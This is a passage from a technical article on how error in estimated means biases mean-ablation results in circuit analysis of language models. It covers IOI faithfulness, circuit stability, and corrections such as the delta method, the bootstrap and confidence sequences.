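Fitting the constants on one set of inputs and evaluating them on another avoids the downward bias. Li and Janson do this for causal tracing, using 60% of their data for fitting and 40% for testing. The risk of overfitting is greater in a circuit search because the best constants depend on which connections remain, so Li and Janson fit the constants and select the connections at the same time. The search adjusts about 120,000 numbers to lower the loss, 768 for each of the 156 heads and MLP layers, while also choosing the circuit. On new inputs, an error in these constants can only raise the expected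 loss above its minimum for the chosen circuit, whereas an error in the mean can raise or lower the result.

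## What experiments show about sensitivity to the reference sample

To measure how error in the mean affects a result, an experimenter has to change only the reference sample. Miller and colleagues did this for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They set the heads outside the circuit to their means over ABC prompts and repeated the test with different numbers of these prompts. The share of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered rose monotonically with the number of ABC prompts.

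The intact model's logit difference doesn't depend on any mean, so the rise came from the circuit's logit difference. The original score of 87% was based on about seven prompts per template. A larger reference sample would probably have raised the score and made the same 26 heads look like a better explanation of the task.

Noise in the mean would not normally produce a steady rise, so a steady rise suggests that estimates from small samples are off in a consistent direction. This evidence would be weaker if the larger samples contained the smaller ones, because successive means would then share many inputs and could drift one way by chance.

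### Whether plug-in bias explains the rise

Plug-in bias is a plausible explanation, but it lowers the score in small samples only if the logit difference curves downwards around the mean, averaged over the directions in which the activations vary. This is not guaranteed, because the logit difference can curve either way.

Normalisation is one possible source of downward curvature. Sampling error makes the estimated mean vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks the circuit heads' contribution in favour of the correct name. The names left over in the mean come from unrelated prompts, so on average they favour neither of the two names being compared. This would make the logit difference smaller when the mean is estimated from few prompts, but the published experiment doesn't test this conjecture.

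Faithfulness was also systematically lower when Miller and colleagues replaced the mean over 100 ABC prompts with the activation from a single ABC prompt. The difference was significant when they ablated nodes (p = 0.00001) but not when they ablated edges. If the curvature is roughly constant, the expected score with n prompts lies 1/n of the way from the true-mean score to the resampling score. If these two scores were 90% and 70%, the expected score would be 87.1% with seven prompts, 89.3% with thirty and 89.8% with a hundred. Almost all of the rise would come in the first few dozen prompts per mean, so a rise that continued well beyond that would need another explanation.

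The main alternative explanation is template coverage. A small reference set misses some of the 15 IOI templates. Seven prompts drawn at random cover about six templates on average, 15 cover about ten, and 100 cover nearly all. If the mean is pooled across templates, a small set gives a mean that reflects the grammar of only a few templates and fits evaluation prompts from the others poorly.

In a random sample, this is still sampling error, but the differences between templates may be too large for an expansion around the mean to describe their effect. The problem is worse if the prompts come in a fixed order of templates, because a small set then comes from a different distribution, and adding prompts changes which mean the experimenter is estimating. An experiment that kept all 15 templates in equal proportion and varied the number of prompts from each would separate the two explanations.

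### Other choices that move the same score

Miller and colleagues also varied choices other than sample size on this circuit. Faithfulness was substantially higher when they ablated edges instead of nodes. With edge ablation at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output favored the correct name more strongly than the full model's does. Edge ablation removes more than node ablation because it also cuts connections between the circuit's own heads that the circuit's description leaves out. Since removing these connections raised the score, some of them presumably push the output away from the correct name. The high score counts against the circuit because this version of the test most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

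Faithfulness also depended on the evaluation prompts. It was systematically higher when the correct name came second in the opening clause than when it came first. An experimenter who changed the mix of evaluation prompts along with the reference sample could mistake this difference for an effect of the mean.

A comparison between mean and resample ablation can also be affected by which inputs each method uses, as well as how many. Miller and colleagues tested another circuit, in the language model Pythia 2.8B, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. When they mean-ablated the whole model, its accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. When they resampled, its accuracy was 0%. This gap comes from how they paired the inputs and has little to do with how many they averaged. They always paired each athlete with one from a different sport, so the replacement activations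 always pointed to a wrong answer. If the sports were equally common and the pairing were random, the replacement would match the right sport about a third of the time, and accuracy would again be near 33%.

For a third circuit, which completes Python documentation in a small attention-only model, mean ablation of edges gave significantly better scores than resampling. On IOI, the significant difference was with nodes. It is hard to predict from one circuit how much the replacement value will matter in another.

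### Very large percentages on single prompts

The percentage of the logit difference that the IOI circuit recovers varies widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Averaging these percentages gave a substantially higher result than the original method, which averages the logit differences.

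Such scores can arise when the denominator, the intact model's logit difference, is close to zero. GPT-2 small's logit difference averages 3.56, but it is negative on 0.7% of prompts, so it is presumably close to zero on some others. If the intact model has a logit difference of 0.01 and the circuit has 2, the circuit recovers 20,000%. A small denominator also magnifies the effect of error in the mean. An error that changes the circuit's logit difference by 0.2 changes this prompt's score by 2,000 percentage points, compared with about six for an average prompt. A few prompts can therefore determine how sensitive an average of these percentages is to the reference sample.

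Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied these extreme scores in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of a circuit's score from a perfect 1, on IOI and two other tasks, one of which was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and around 80 with a larger circuit. They searched for a circuit on each prompt separately, so the extreme value didn't come from averaging over prompts that need different circuits.

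The worst scores usually occurred on prompts where the intact model's response was close to zero. The difference between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. That is convincing for the extreme scores, but small denominators less obviously explain a 50-point spread in the middle half of the prompts. Miller and colleagues are stricter about that spread, because a circuit's accurate average may combine scores far above 100% with scores below zero.

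### Changing the task prompts

Most studies of instability change the prompts used to find a circuit, and many don't use mean ablation. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured edge effects in GPT-2 small by replacing each edge's activation with its value on a paired, altered prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half the mean effect. If that holds, averaging over 100 inputs gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean effect, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

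Finding a circuit is harder because the experimenter keeps or drops each edge by comparing its average effect with a cutoff, and a small change in the average can reverse that decision. Search methods usually approximate the effects with gradients to save computation, and the standard deviation of the approximate effects often exceeded their mean.

Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences with a bootstrap, repeating the whole analysis on 100 sets of prompts drawn with replacement from the original dataset. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which for two circuits of 100 edges each means about 72 shared edges.

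The average covers eight combinations of model and task. Subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small inflates it, with a perfect index of 1.00 for circuits that had only one edge. The other seven average 0.50, ranging from 0.33 for choosing a later year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to 0.69 for subject–verb agreement in the same model.

Circuits were more stable across new datasets from the same generators, with an average index of 0.790, than across resamples of one dataset. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of them, so it has less variety than a new dataset of the same size.

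The replacement activations came from paired prompts, so none of this variation comes from error in an estimated mean. Some of it comes from the gradient approximation, which a larger reference sample would not improve. The standard method, EAP-IG, moves the input gradually from the altered prompt to the original and multiplies the average gradient along the way by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the activation's change in that step. Suppose the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the activation changes by 10 entirely in the second half. EAP-IG gives a score of 0.5 × 10 = 5, but the stepwise method gives 0 because the activation changes only when the output is not sensitive to it. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, the circuits found by the stepwise method overlapped with each other at least as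 much as those found by EAP-IG, and often more.

#### A proposed threshold for stability

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and reporting other circuits with a caveat. They describe the threshold as tentative, and only the single-edge circuit passes in their own bootstrap tests. For a circuit found with mean ablation, such a test would also have to redraw the reference inputs, because otherwise every repetition would share the same error in the mean.

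Failing the threshold doesn't show that the circuits work differently. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model reads a sequence such as A B C D, later reads A B C again, and has to predict D. They used words from four frequency ranges, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. The circuits' edges differed, even between repeated extractions from the same range, but the circuits performed much the same computation. Edges found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

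To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The same procedure correctly found that the circuits for the two rules did different things. All of these experiments used resample ablation, so they don't measure error in a mean. But they imply that if a larger reference sample changed a circuit's edges, the experimenter would still need to test whether the new circuit behaves differently.

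In GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of subject–verb agreement templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common, and concluded that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Most of their evidence is about which edges score highly, so the circuits could still perform the same computation. But they also report that, in one case, a circuit chosen on one prompt to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs on another, which is harder to reconcile with a shared mechanism. If templates rely on different components, activations probably differ between templates too, which would make template coverage a more plausible cause of the rise in faithfulness on IOI.

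### Pooled and per-position means

Méloux and colleagues also compared three replacement values using the same search method: the activation from a paired prompt, a single mean over all positions, and a separate mean for each position. The table shows the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. "Later year" is the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete a range of years.

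| Model and task | Paired prompt | Pooled mean | Per-position mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, verb agreement | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, later year | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, IOI | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, verb agreement | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

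The per-position mean gives a higher error than the pooled mean in five of the seven rows, and more than twice the error on the later-year task. This is a little surprising, because a per-position mean keeps positional information and should do less damage. Sampling error could explain the result, since each per-position mean is computed from far fewer activations.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate sampling noise. The two means remove different information, so the ablations measure different things. The replacement value also affects which edges the search selects. On the later-year task, it selected 28 edges with the pooled mean and 33 with the per-position mean. To isolate sampling noise, one could keep the 33 edges fixed and estimate the per-position means from many more inputs. If the error fell from 0.41 towards 0.19, sampling noise would be the likely cause of the higher error.

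The differences on IOI in the two Llama models deserve less weight. Those circuits have only five to eight edges and disagree with the full model on roughly two-thirds or more of inputs, so none explains the task well.

Méloux and colleagues varied several choices together on the later-year task in GPT-2 small, including the data, the replacement value and the scoring method. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one of the 330 resulting circuits, but only seven appeared in more than 80% of them. These results indicate the total uncertainty, but not how much of it comes from the mean.

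### Averages over one, several or a thousand inputs

In *Explaining the Explainer*, Van Breda and Acar (2026) compared mean ablation with resampling outside language models, in a transformer that reads numerical data and predicts the formula behind it. They looked for the components responsible for operators such as sine and logarithm. For mean ablation, they averaged activations over 1,000 equations from the model's training data. For one form of resampling, they replaced the operator in each formula with several alternatives and averaged the resulting activations. For another, they used only the most closely related operator, such as cosine for sine.

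They first ablated all the components under study and checked whether the correct operator was still among the model's top three predictions, which should be rare after a good ablation.

| Operator | One related operator | Average over several alternatives | Mean over 1,000 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| Logarithm | 33% | 54% | 12% |

For sine, averaging more inputs removes more information about the operator, as one would expect if sample size were the main factor. For logarithm, however, averaging several alternatives removes less than using a single one. The inputs differ in kind as well as number, so the choice of alternatives evidently matters too. Van Breda and Acar concluded that mean ablation, combined with a test of the model's accuracy, was the most reliable way to find correct circuits. They also describe the method as "dataset-sensitive", because the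 experimenter has to choose which equations to average.

### Testing a whole range of replacement values

One can check whether a circuit would still work if the replacement value changed, instead of estimating the mean more accurately. Hadad and colleagues did this for small image classifiers. They started with the full network and removed neurons or filters one at a time, as long as the circuit's output stayed within a set tolerance of the network's. They ran this search twice, first with the removed parts fixed at zero and then with them fixed at their means over 100 training samples.

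They then used a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. It checked whether the circuit would stay within the tolerance for every combination of values that the removed parts could take over a continuous range of inputs. They joined a copy of the circuit to the full network, so that the full network's activations on an input from the range replace those of the removed parts in the copy. The table gives the percentage of circuits that failed this check.

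| Image dataset | Found with zeros | Found with means | Found with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 53.6% | 66.7% | 0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 42.0% | 44.3% | 0% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 62.0% | 59.5% | 0% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 42.9% | 36.7% | 0% |

In the last column, every removal had to pass the verifier during the search, so the circuits pass by construction. They were about the same size as the others. On CIFAR-10, for example, they had 65.6 filters on average, compared with 64.1 for circuits found with means. The search took much longer, about 90 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with less than a second for a search with zeros or means.

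Circuits found with zeros, which have no estimation error, failed about as often as those found with means, so the high failure rates don't show that 100 samples are too few to estimate the mean. The check is also much stricter than a test of sampling error, because a circuit fails if even one combination of values in the range breaks it. Sampling error shifts the estimated mean in one random direction, usually by a small fraction of the activation's spread, and may not bring it near that combination. A circuit that passes is safe from error in the mean if the true and estimated means both lie within the range the verifier checked. This also has to be checked, because the average of several activations can be a combination that the network never produces.

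## How to measure and reduce the error

The right error bar for a mean-ablation effect depends on what the experimenter claims. In the running example, G(v) = 0.1(v − 1.5)² and the activation has mean 2 and standard deviation 3. Suppose seven reference inputs give an estimated mean of μ̂ = 3.

| What the claim is about | Quantity | Value | Errors the interval has to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| This stored replacement vector | G(μ̂) | 0.225 | Evaluation noise |
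| The procedure of averaging seven inputs | E[G(μ̂)] | 0.154 | Evaluation noise and reference noise |
| The true mean | G(μ) | 0.025 | Both kinds of noise and the plug-in bias |

In each case the effect is this value minus the intact model's average output. The usual standard error is enough if a paper publishes μ̂ and claims only that substituting it changes the output by a certain amount. A comparison with the original IOI score of 87% requires estimating the mean as in the original, with about seven prompts per template, because a better mean would change the score for reasons unrelated to the circuit. A claim about what the component contributes requires the true mean.

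### The delta method

The delta method estimates the reference noise as gᵀΣg/n, where g is the slope of the output at μ̂. Computing g takes one backward pass per evaluation input. A backward pass, which is also used in training, calculates how the output responds to each intermediate value and takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

1. Run the ablated model on each evaluation input and take the gradient of f(xⱼ, v) at v = μ̂.
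2. Average the m gradients to get ĝ.
3. For each reference input, compute the single number sᵢ = ĝᵀa(xᵢ).
4. Divide the sample variance of these n numbers by n.

The variance of ĝᵀa(x) is ĝᵀΣĝ, so the experimenter can estimate it from the scalars sᵢ = ĝᵀa(xᵢ) without forming Σ, which has 768 × 768 entries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Dividing this variance by n and adding V/m, where V is the variance of the per-input effects, gives the total variance. If the sᵢ have a standard deviation of 1, with n = 100, V = 4 and m = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.01 + 0.0004) ≈ 0.10. The evaluation term V/m alone would give 0.02.

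The same backward pass gives the gradients for every component ablated in that run. If the experimenter sums each reference input's projections over the components before taking the variance, the result includes the covariances between components. When the mean pools tokens from documents of equal length, the experimenter can account for the correlation between tokens by averaging the projections within each document, taking the variance of these averages across documents, and dividing by the number of documents. These calculations need the individual reference activations, so a script that keeps only a running total has to run the reference sample again.

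The method fails for accuracy and other counts, which have no useful gradient. It also fails near a flat point of G. If μ̂ were 1.5 in the running example, the slope and the estimated error would both be zero, although the true standard deviation at n = 7 is about 0.21. The method also leaves out the plug-in bias.

Noise in ĝ causes the opposite problem. If C is the covariance of the gradients across evaluation inputs, then

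E[ĝᵀΣĝ] ≈ gᵀΣg + tr(ΣC)/m.

For example, with 768 coordinates of variance 1, a gradient g of length 0.1, and per-input gradients with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate, the first term is 0.01. With 100 evaluation inputs, the second term is 0.077, so the estimated standard error is nearly three times the correct value. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is about 4% too large. To remove this bias, one can average the gradients separately over two halves of the evaluation sample, project the reference activations on both averages, and use the covariance of the two projections instead of a variance. The errors in the two halves are independent, so their product averages to zero.

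The gradients are also worth checking. Guo and colleagues compared theirs with finite differences along 120 directions in each model, using double precision for Llama-3.1-8B. None of their analyses took more than about two GPU-hours per model.

### Resampling both samples

A two-way bootstrap needs no gradient. The experimenter repeats these steps a few hundred times:

1. Draw n reference inputs with replacement from the original n and average their stored activations.
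2. Draw m evaluation inputs with replacement from the original m.
3. Ablate with the new mean on the new evaluation sample and record the effect.

The standard deviation of the recorded effects estimates the total standard error. With 200 repetitions and 1,000 evaluation inputs, the bootstrap takes 200,000 ablated runs. Running each distinct input only once per resample reduces this to about 126,000, because a resample contains about 63% of the original inputs.

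The unit of resampling should be whatever the experimenter drew independently. For web text, that means whole documents, not tokens. For templated prompts, the experimenter should resample prompts within each template if the claim covers only the 15 IOI templates, and resample the templates themselves if it extends to other ways of phrasing the task. The differences that Wu and colleagues found between templates are a reason to resample templates, but with only 15 of them, the resulting interval will be wide and rough.

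When an experiment estimates both the mean and the ablation effect from the same inputs, each repetition should draw one set of inputs and use it for both estimates. Drawing two separate sets would miss the covariance between the errors in the two estimates.

The bootstrap works poorly for small groups. It understates the variance of a mean over seven inputs by one-seventh, and with a single input per group it gives no variation. The plug-in bias also distorts percentile intervals, which take the middle 95% of the bootstrap results without correction. In the running example with seven inputs, the measured value is 0.129 too high on average. Resampling adds about another 0.110, because the resampled means vary around μ̂ as μ̂ varies around μ. The bootstrap results average 0.264, while the true value is 0.025. Subtracting 0.110 twice, once for each layer of bias, lowers the average to about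 0.044.

### Replicate means

A more direct approach is to collect several reference samples, compute a mean from each, and measure the effect with every mean on the same evaluation inputs. Suppose five independent samples of 100 inputs give effects of −0.52, −0.47, −0.55, −0.44 and −0.52. Their sample variance is 0.00195, so the standard deviation due to reference noise is 0.044 for a single sample of 100. If V = 4 and m = 10,000, the standard deviation due to evaluation noise is √(4/10,000) = 0.02. The standard error of a single result combines both and is √(0.00195 + 0.0004) = 0.048.

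This works because the five results share their evaluation inputs, so most of the evaluation noise cancels from the differences between them. A little noise remains because inputs respond differently to a change in the mean. If dᵣⱼ is the effect on input j with mean r, its residual is dᵣⱼ minus the average for mean r, minus the average for input j, plus the overall average. The sum of the squared residuals, divided by (R − 1)(m − 1) for R means and m inputs, estimates the variance of this interaction between mean and input. Dividing that estimate by m gives the amount to subtract from the variance between means to remove the remaining noise.

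Replicates include the effects of curvature and work for accuracy as well as for smooth metrics. They also take a lot of compute, requiring Rn reference runs and Rm ablated runs. Five replicates give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with a typical error of about 35% if the results are normally distributed.

Once the variance is known, it is better to combine the five samples into a single mean over 500 inputs than to average the five effects. Both methods give about the same noise, but averaging the effects leaves the plug-in bias at its n = 100 level, while using the combined mean reduces it to a fifth of that.

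### The effect as a function of sample size

An experimenter can see the bias by plotting the effect against n. For example, 128 reference inputs can provide sixteen means of 8 inputs, eight means of 16, and so on up to one mean of 128. The experimenter measures the effect with each mean, which takes 31 sets of ablated runs, and averages the effects at each size. Groups of the same size don't overlap, and each group should contain the templates in equal proportion as far as possible, so that template coverage doesn't change with n.

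If the bias is proportional to 1/n, each doubling of n should change the result by half as much as the doubling before it. In the running example the expected values are 0.138, 0.081, 0.053, 0.039 and 0.032, with gaps of 0.056, 0.028, 0.014 and 0.007. These values lie on a straight line when plotted against 1/n, and the line reaches 0.025, the value for the true mean, at 1/n = 0. A clear bend means the second-order expansion does not describe the model over this range.

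If the line is straight, two extra evaluations are enough to remove the bias. Split the reference sample at random into halves A and B, and combine the results as

T = 2G(μ̂) − ½[G(μ̂_A) + G(μ̂_B)].

Write the bias at sample size n as c/n. Each half has n/2 inputs and so a bias of 2c/n. The expected value of T is then 2(G(μ) + c/n) − (G(μ) + 2c/n) = G(μ). For a quadratic G, substituting δ = ½(δ_A + δ_B) gives the full expression:

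T = G(μ) + gᵀδ + ½ δ_AᵀHδ_B.

The squared errors that caused the bias cancel, leaving the product of two independent errors, which averages to zero. The linear noise gᵀδ is unchanged.

Suppose eight inputs in the running example give half-sample means of 3.0 and 1.6 and a full mean of 2.3. Ablating with these means gives results of 0.225, 0.001 and 0.064 respectively, so T = 0.128 − 0.113 = 0.015. This is closer to the true value of 0.025 than the uncorrected 0.064.

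The correction doesn't always reduce the error, because the product term adds noise. With eight normally distributed inputs in this example, the typical error (the root mean square, which combines bias and noise) is 0.22 without correction and 0.25 with one split. Averaging T over many random splits lowers it to 0.20. The correction helps much more when the bias comes from many directions. In the earlier case of 768 curved coordinates with n = 100, it removes a bias of 0.038 and barely changes the noise, which stays at about 0.010.

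T can also be negative, although the loss is never negative. For example, it is −0.225 when the half-sample means are 3 and 0. Setting negative values to zero before averaging over splits or components would bring back an upward bias.

### How many inputs to use

For a fixed evaluation sample, the reference sample adds gᵀΣg/n to the variance. Setting this equal to ε², where ε is the largest acceptable standard error from the mean, gives

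n = gᵀΣg / ε².

If gᵀΣg = 1, a standard error of 0.05 requires 400 inputs, and 0.01 requires 10,000. You can estimate gᵀΣg from a pilot sample with the delta method. With 50 pilot inputs, the estimate is typically off by about 20%, and so is the n calculated from it. For correlated tokens, n is the effective sample size.

This formula accounts for noise but not for the plug-in bias. In the example with 768 coordinates, 100 inputs are enough for a standard error of 0.01, but reducing the bias to 0.01 without correction takes 384 inputs.

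Often the experimenter wants to limit the total error and has to divide compute between the two samples. Let A = gᵀΣg, and let a reference input cost c₁ model runs and an evaluation input c₂. One more unit of compute buys 1/c₁ reference inputs, which lowers A/n by about A/(c₁n²). Spent on evaluation, it lowers V/m by V/(c₂m²). At the best split the two reductions are equal, so

n/m = √( A c₂ / (V c₁) ).

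For a total standard error of ε, this gives

n = √(A/c₁) · S/ε² and m = √(V/c₂) · S/ε², with S = √(Ac₁) + √(Vc₂).

This example uses A = 1, V = 4 and ε = 0.05. Each reference input takes one run. Each evaluation input takes two runs to ablate one head, or 145 to ablate each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small in turn.

| | Reference inputs | Evaluation inputs | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 1,531 | 2,165 | 5,900 |
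| All 144 heads | 10,033 | 1,666 | 252,000 |

When a study covers all 144 heads, a reference input takes less than 1% as much compute as an evaluation input, because one run supplies the activations of every head. It therefore makes sense to use six times as many reference inputs as evaluation inputs. Studies that average over a hundred prompts and evaluate on thousands do the reverse. The calculation assumes that all heads have the same A and V. If they differ, the head with the largest variance, or the one whose ranking matters most, should determine the sample sizes.

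### Keeping an input out of its own mean

If the reference and evaluation samples are separate, no evaluation input contributes to its own replacement value. When data are scarce, leave-one-out means achieve the same thing with a single sample. For input j, the replacement is

μ̂₋ⱼ = (nμ̂ − a(xⱼ)) / (n − 1).

This takes one subtraction and no extra model runs. For pooled tokens, one leaves out the whole document, because its other tokens also carry information about the one being replaced.

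Leave-one-out means remove the leak but not the plug-in bias. In the earlier example where the best replacement differed between inputs, a shared sample of seven understated the loss by 0.129, while leave-one-out means overstate it by 0.9/6 = 0.15. This error is about as large, but it comes only from the curvature of G, so a larger sample or an adapted half-sample correction can reduce it. The means for different inputs are still computed from overlapping samples, so the standard deviation of the effects divided by √m still underestimates the standard error.

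### Means with few inputs behind them

Where few prompts are long enough to reach a position, shrinkage can combine that position's own noisy mean with the pooled mean:

μ̃ᵢ = wᵢ μ̂ᵢ + (1 − wᵢ) μ̂_pool, with wᵢ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/nᵢ).

Here nᵢ is the number of inputs that reach position i, σ² is the variance between inputs at one position, and τ² is the variance of the true means between positions. Subtracting the part due to sampling noise from the variance of the estimated means gives an estimate of τ². With σ² = 1, τ² = 0.1 and five inputs, the weight on the position's own mean is one-third. The expected squared error is 0.2 for the position's own mean, 0.1 for an accurate pooled mean and 0.067 for the combination. With 100 inputs the weight is 0.91, so shrinkage makes little difference.

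The formula assumes that positions are roughly alike. A first token with massive activations should have its own mean and be excluded from the pooled mean. Shrinkage can also remove a positional code that later layers depend on if τ² is small on average over coordinates but large along one direction.

Robust averages, such as a median or a mean that drops the most extreme values, are less sensitive to outliers, but they estimate something other than the mean. A latent that fires on 1% of inputs has a median of zero, so replacing its activation with the median is zero ablation. Unlike the mean, the coordinatewise median of a set of vectors also depends on the choice of axes. A robust average can be a reasonable baseline, but the experimenter should report it as a different ablation, not as a better estimate of μ.

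Méloux and colleagues suggest shrinkage and robust statistics as future work for averaging edge scores, not activations. Their results show how much the choice of average can matter for edge scores. On the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with replacement values from paired prompts, they changed only how they combined the scores. Summing them gave a circuit of 16 edges, and taking the median gave one of 10. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs, but their Jaccard indices with the most central of the seven circuits compared were 0.57 for the sum and 0.09 for the median.

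### Intervals that allow stopping early

Experimenters often watch a result as data comes in and stop once it looks clear. This invalidates an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which holds only for a sample size chosen beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies confidence sequences to this problem. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every evaluation input, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value. The experimenter can therefore check the result at any time and stop for any reason without invalidating the interval.

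The score for each input has to lie between 0 and 1. In Asiaee's simpler construction, the interval after m inputs has a half-width of

√( log(2/δₘ) / (2m) ), with δₘ = 6δ/(π²m²),

where δ is the allowed error probability, such as 0.05. This is Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any scores in the range, with the error probability divided among all possible stopping times. The δₘ add up to exactly δ. With 2,000 inputs the half-width is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single look at a sample size fixed in advance.

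A second construction uses bets. For each candidate mean θ, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the scores do not average θ. After m scores Yₜ the gambler has

Kₘ(θ) = (1 + λ₁(Y₁ − θ)) × … × (1 + λₘ(Yₘ − θ)),

where each stake λₜ depends only on earlier scores. If θ is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval therefore consists of the values of θ against which the gambler hasn't reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the money grows quickly against wrong values and the interval becomes narrow.

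Asiaee tested both constructions on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The experiment ran the model on a corrupted prompt, restored the circuit's activations from the intact prompt, and measured the fraction of the lost logit difference that was recovered, clipped to the range 0 to 1. The table gives the number of prompts needed, up to a maximum of 2,000, to establish that the average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

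| | 3 heads | 7 heads | 9 heads | 11 heads | 13 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated recovery | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Prompts for at least 0.90, Hoeffding | Not reached | Not reached | 1,973 | 1,954 | 1,875 |
| Prompts for at least 0.90, betting | 110 | 118 | 104 | 104 | 102 |
| Prompts for at least 0.95, betting | 840 | 1,545 | 413 | 369 | 357 |

Hoeffding intervals did not establish 0.95 for any circuit. After 2,000 prompts, their half-width was about 0.070, compared with 0.005 for betting intervals. Asiaee reports a 10 to 30 times saving from using betting intervals instead of Hoeffding intervals, on these circuits and on small image classifiers. This is not a saving over intervals based on the usual standard error, which can be narrower than either for a large sample of fixed size.

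Limiting the scores to the range also changes their average. If a circuit recovers 150% on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, the average is 100% without the limit and 75% with it. The recoveries of about 97% are therefore not comparable with the original IOI score of 87%, which also came from a different intervention.

Hoeffding intervals contained the true value in all 500 simulated runs per setting, including runs in which the interval was checked after every ten inputs. Betting intervals contained it in 93% to 100% of runs, depending partly on the confidence level. Asiaee reports that the betting intervals met the nominal confidence level in every setting.

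#### Whether the guarantee covers the mean

The guarantee does not cover error in a mean estimated beforehand. The IOI experiment has no such mean, because the replacement activations come from the paired prompt. An experimenter could apply the method to mean ablation with a stored μ̂ and a suitably limited metric, but the guarantee would then cover the effect of replacing the activation with μ̂, and the intervals would converge on G(μ̂). With μ̂ = 3 in the running example, and enough evaluation inputs, they would converge on about 0.225 and exclude the true-mean value of 0.025.

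One could make the confidence interval cover the whole estimation procedure, rather than one estimated mean vector, by drawing n new reference inputs for every evaluation input. The scores would then be independent, with expected value E[G(μ̂)]. This requires n extra runs per evaluation input, unless the draws come from a large store of activations, in which case the interval would again leave out the store's own error.

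The half-sample correction can bring the target closer to the true mean. For each evaluation input, one computes

2f(x, μ̂) − ½[f(x, μ̂_A) + f(x, μ̂_B)]

with new reference inputs each time. If f lies between 0 and 1, this score lies between −1 and 2, so it can be rescaled for a confidence sequence. Its average is G(μ) apart from an error of order 1/n². A cheaper and only approximate alternative is to keep one μ̂ and widen the interval by two standard errors from the delta method. This needs a correction for bias as well, and it spends some extra error probability.

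### Choosing on one sample and measuring on another

Guo and colleagues split their prompts to keep the choice of latents from biasing the measured effects. They put a random 80% of the prompts, 7,063 in all, into a selection sample. They use this sample to choose which latents to study, the replacement value for each latent on each task, and the constants for standardising the output. They measure every gradient and effect on the remaining prompts, the evaluation prompts. When they use the evaluation prompts to set the size of an intervention, as they did for adding a multiple of a latent's direction, they label the comparison descriptive and exclude it from the formal inference.

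The method for computing confidence intervals treats each group of prompts with the same task, answer and length as one observation. It estimates the effect within each group of at least three prompts, takes a weighted average over groups, and derives the standard error from the spread between groups. As the number of groups grows, the interval provably contains the true average at least as often as its confidence level states, provided that each group's estimate is unbiased and no group dominates. If the true effect differs between groups, the interval is wider than necessary.

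In simulated activations with the same group sizes as the study's data, nominal 95% intervals for the total first-order effect of ablation contained the true value in 93–94% of cases, and those for the covariance between activation and gradient in 89–93%. Coverage for a third term, which compares a regression slope with the model's average gradient, fell to 82–84% when the activations came from a sparse code, and to 78–80% on tasks with nine groups or fewer.

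Using unbiased estimates matters more than increasing the group size. With 60 groups, the plug-in intervals contained the true value 35% of the time with three prompts per group, 48% with four, and 56% with five. The unbiased intervals contained it 96% to 97% of the time at all three sizes.

These intervals treat the selection sample as fixed, so they apply to the effect of the stored replacement values. Extending them to the true mean is easier for the first-order effect than for a full ablation effect, because the first-order effect is exactly linear in the replacement and has no plug-in bias. One would project the reference activations onto the average gradient, divide the variance of the projections by the number of reference prompts, and add the result to the variance between groups.

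### Rankings and selected sets

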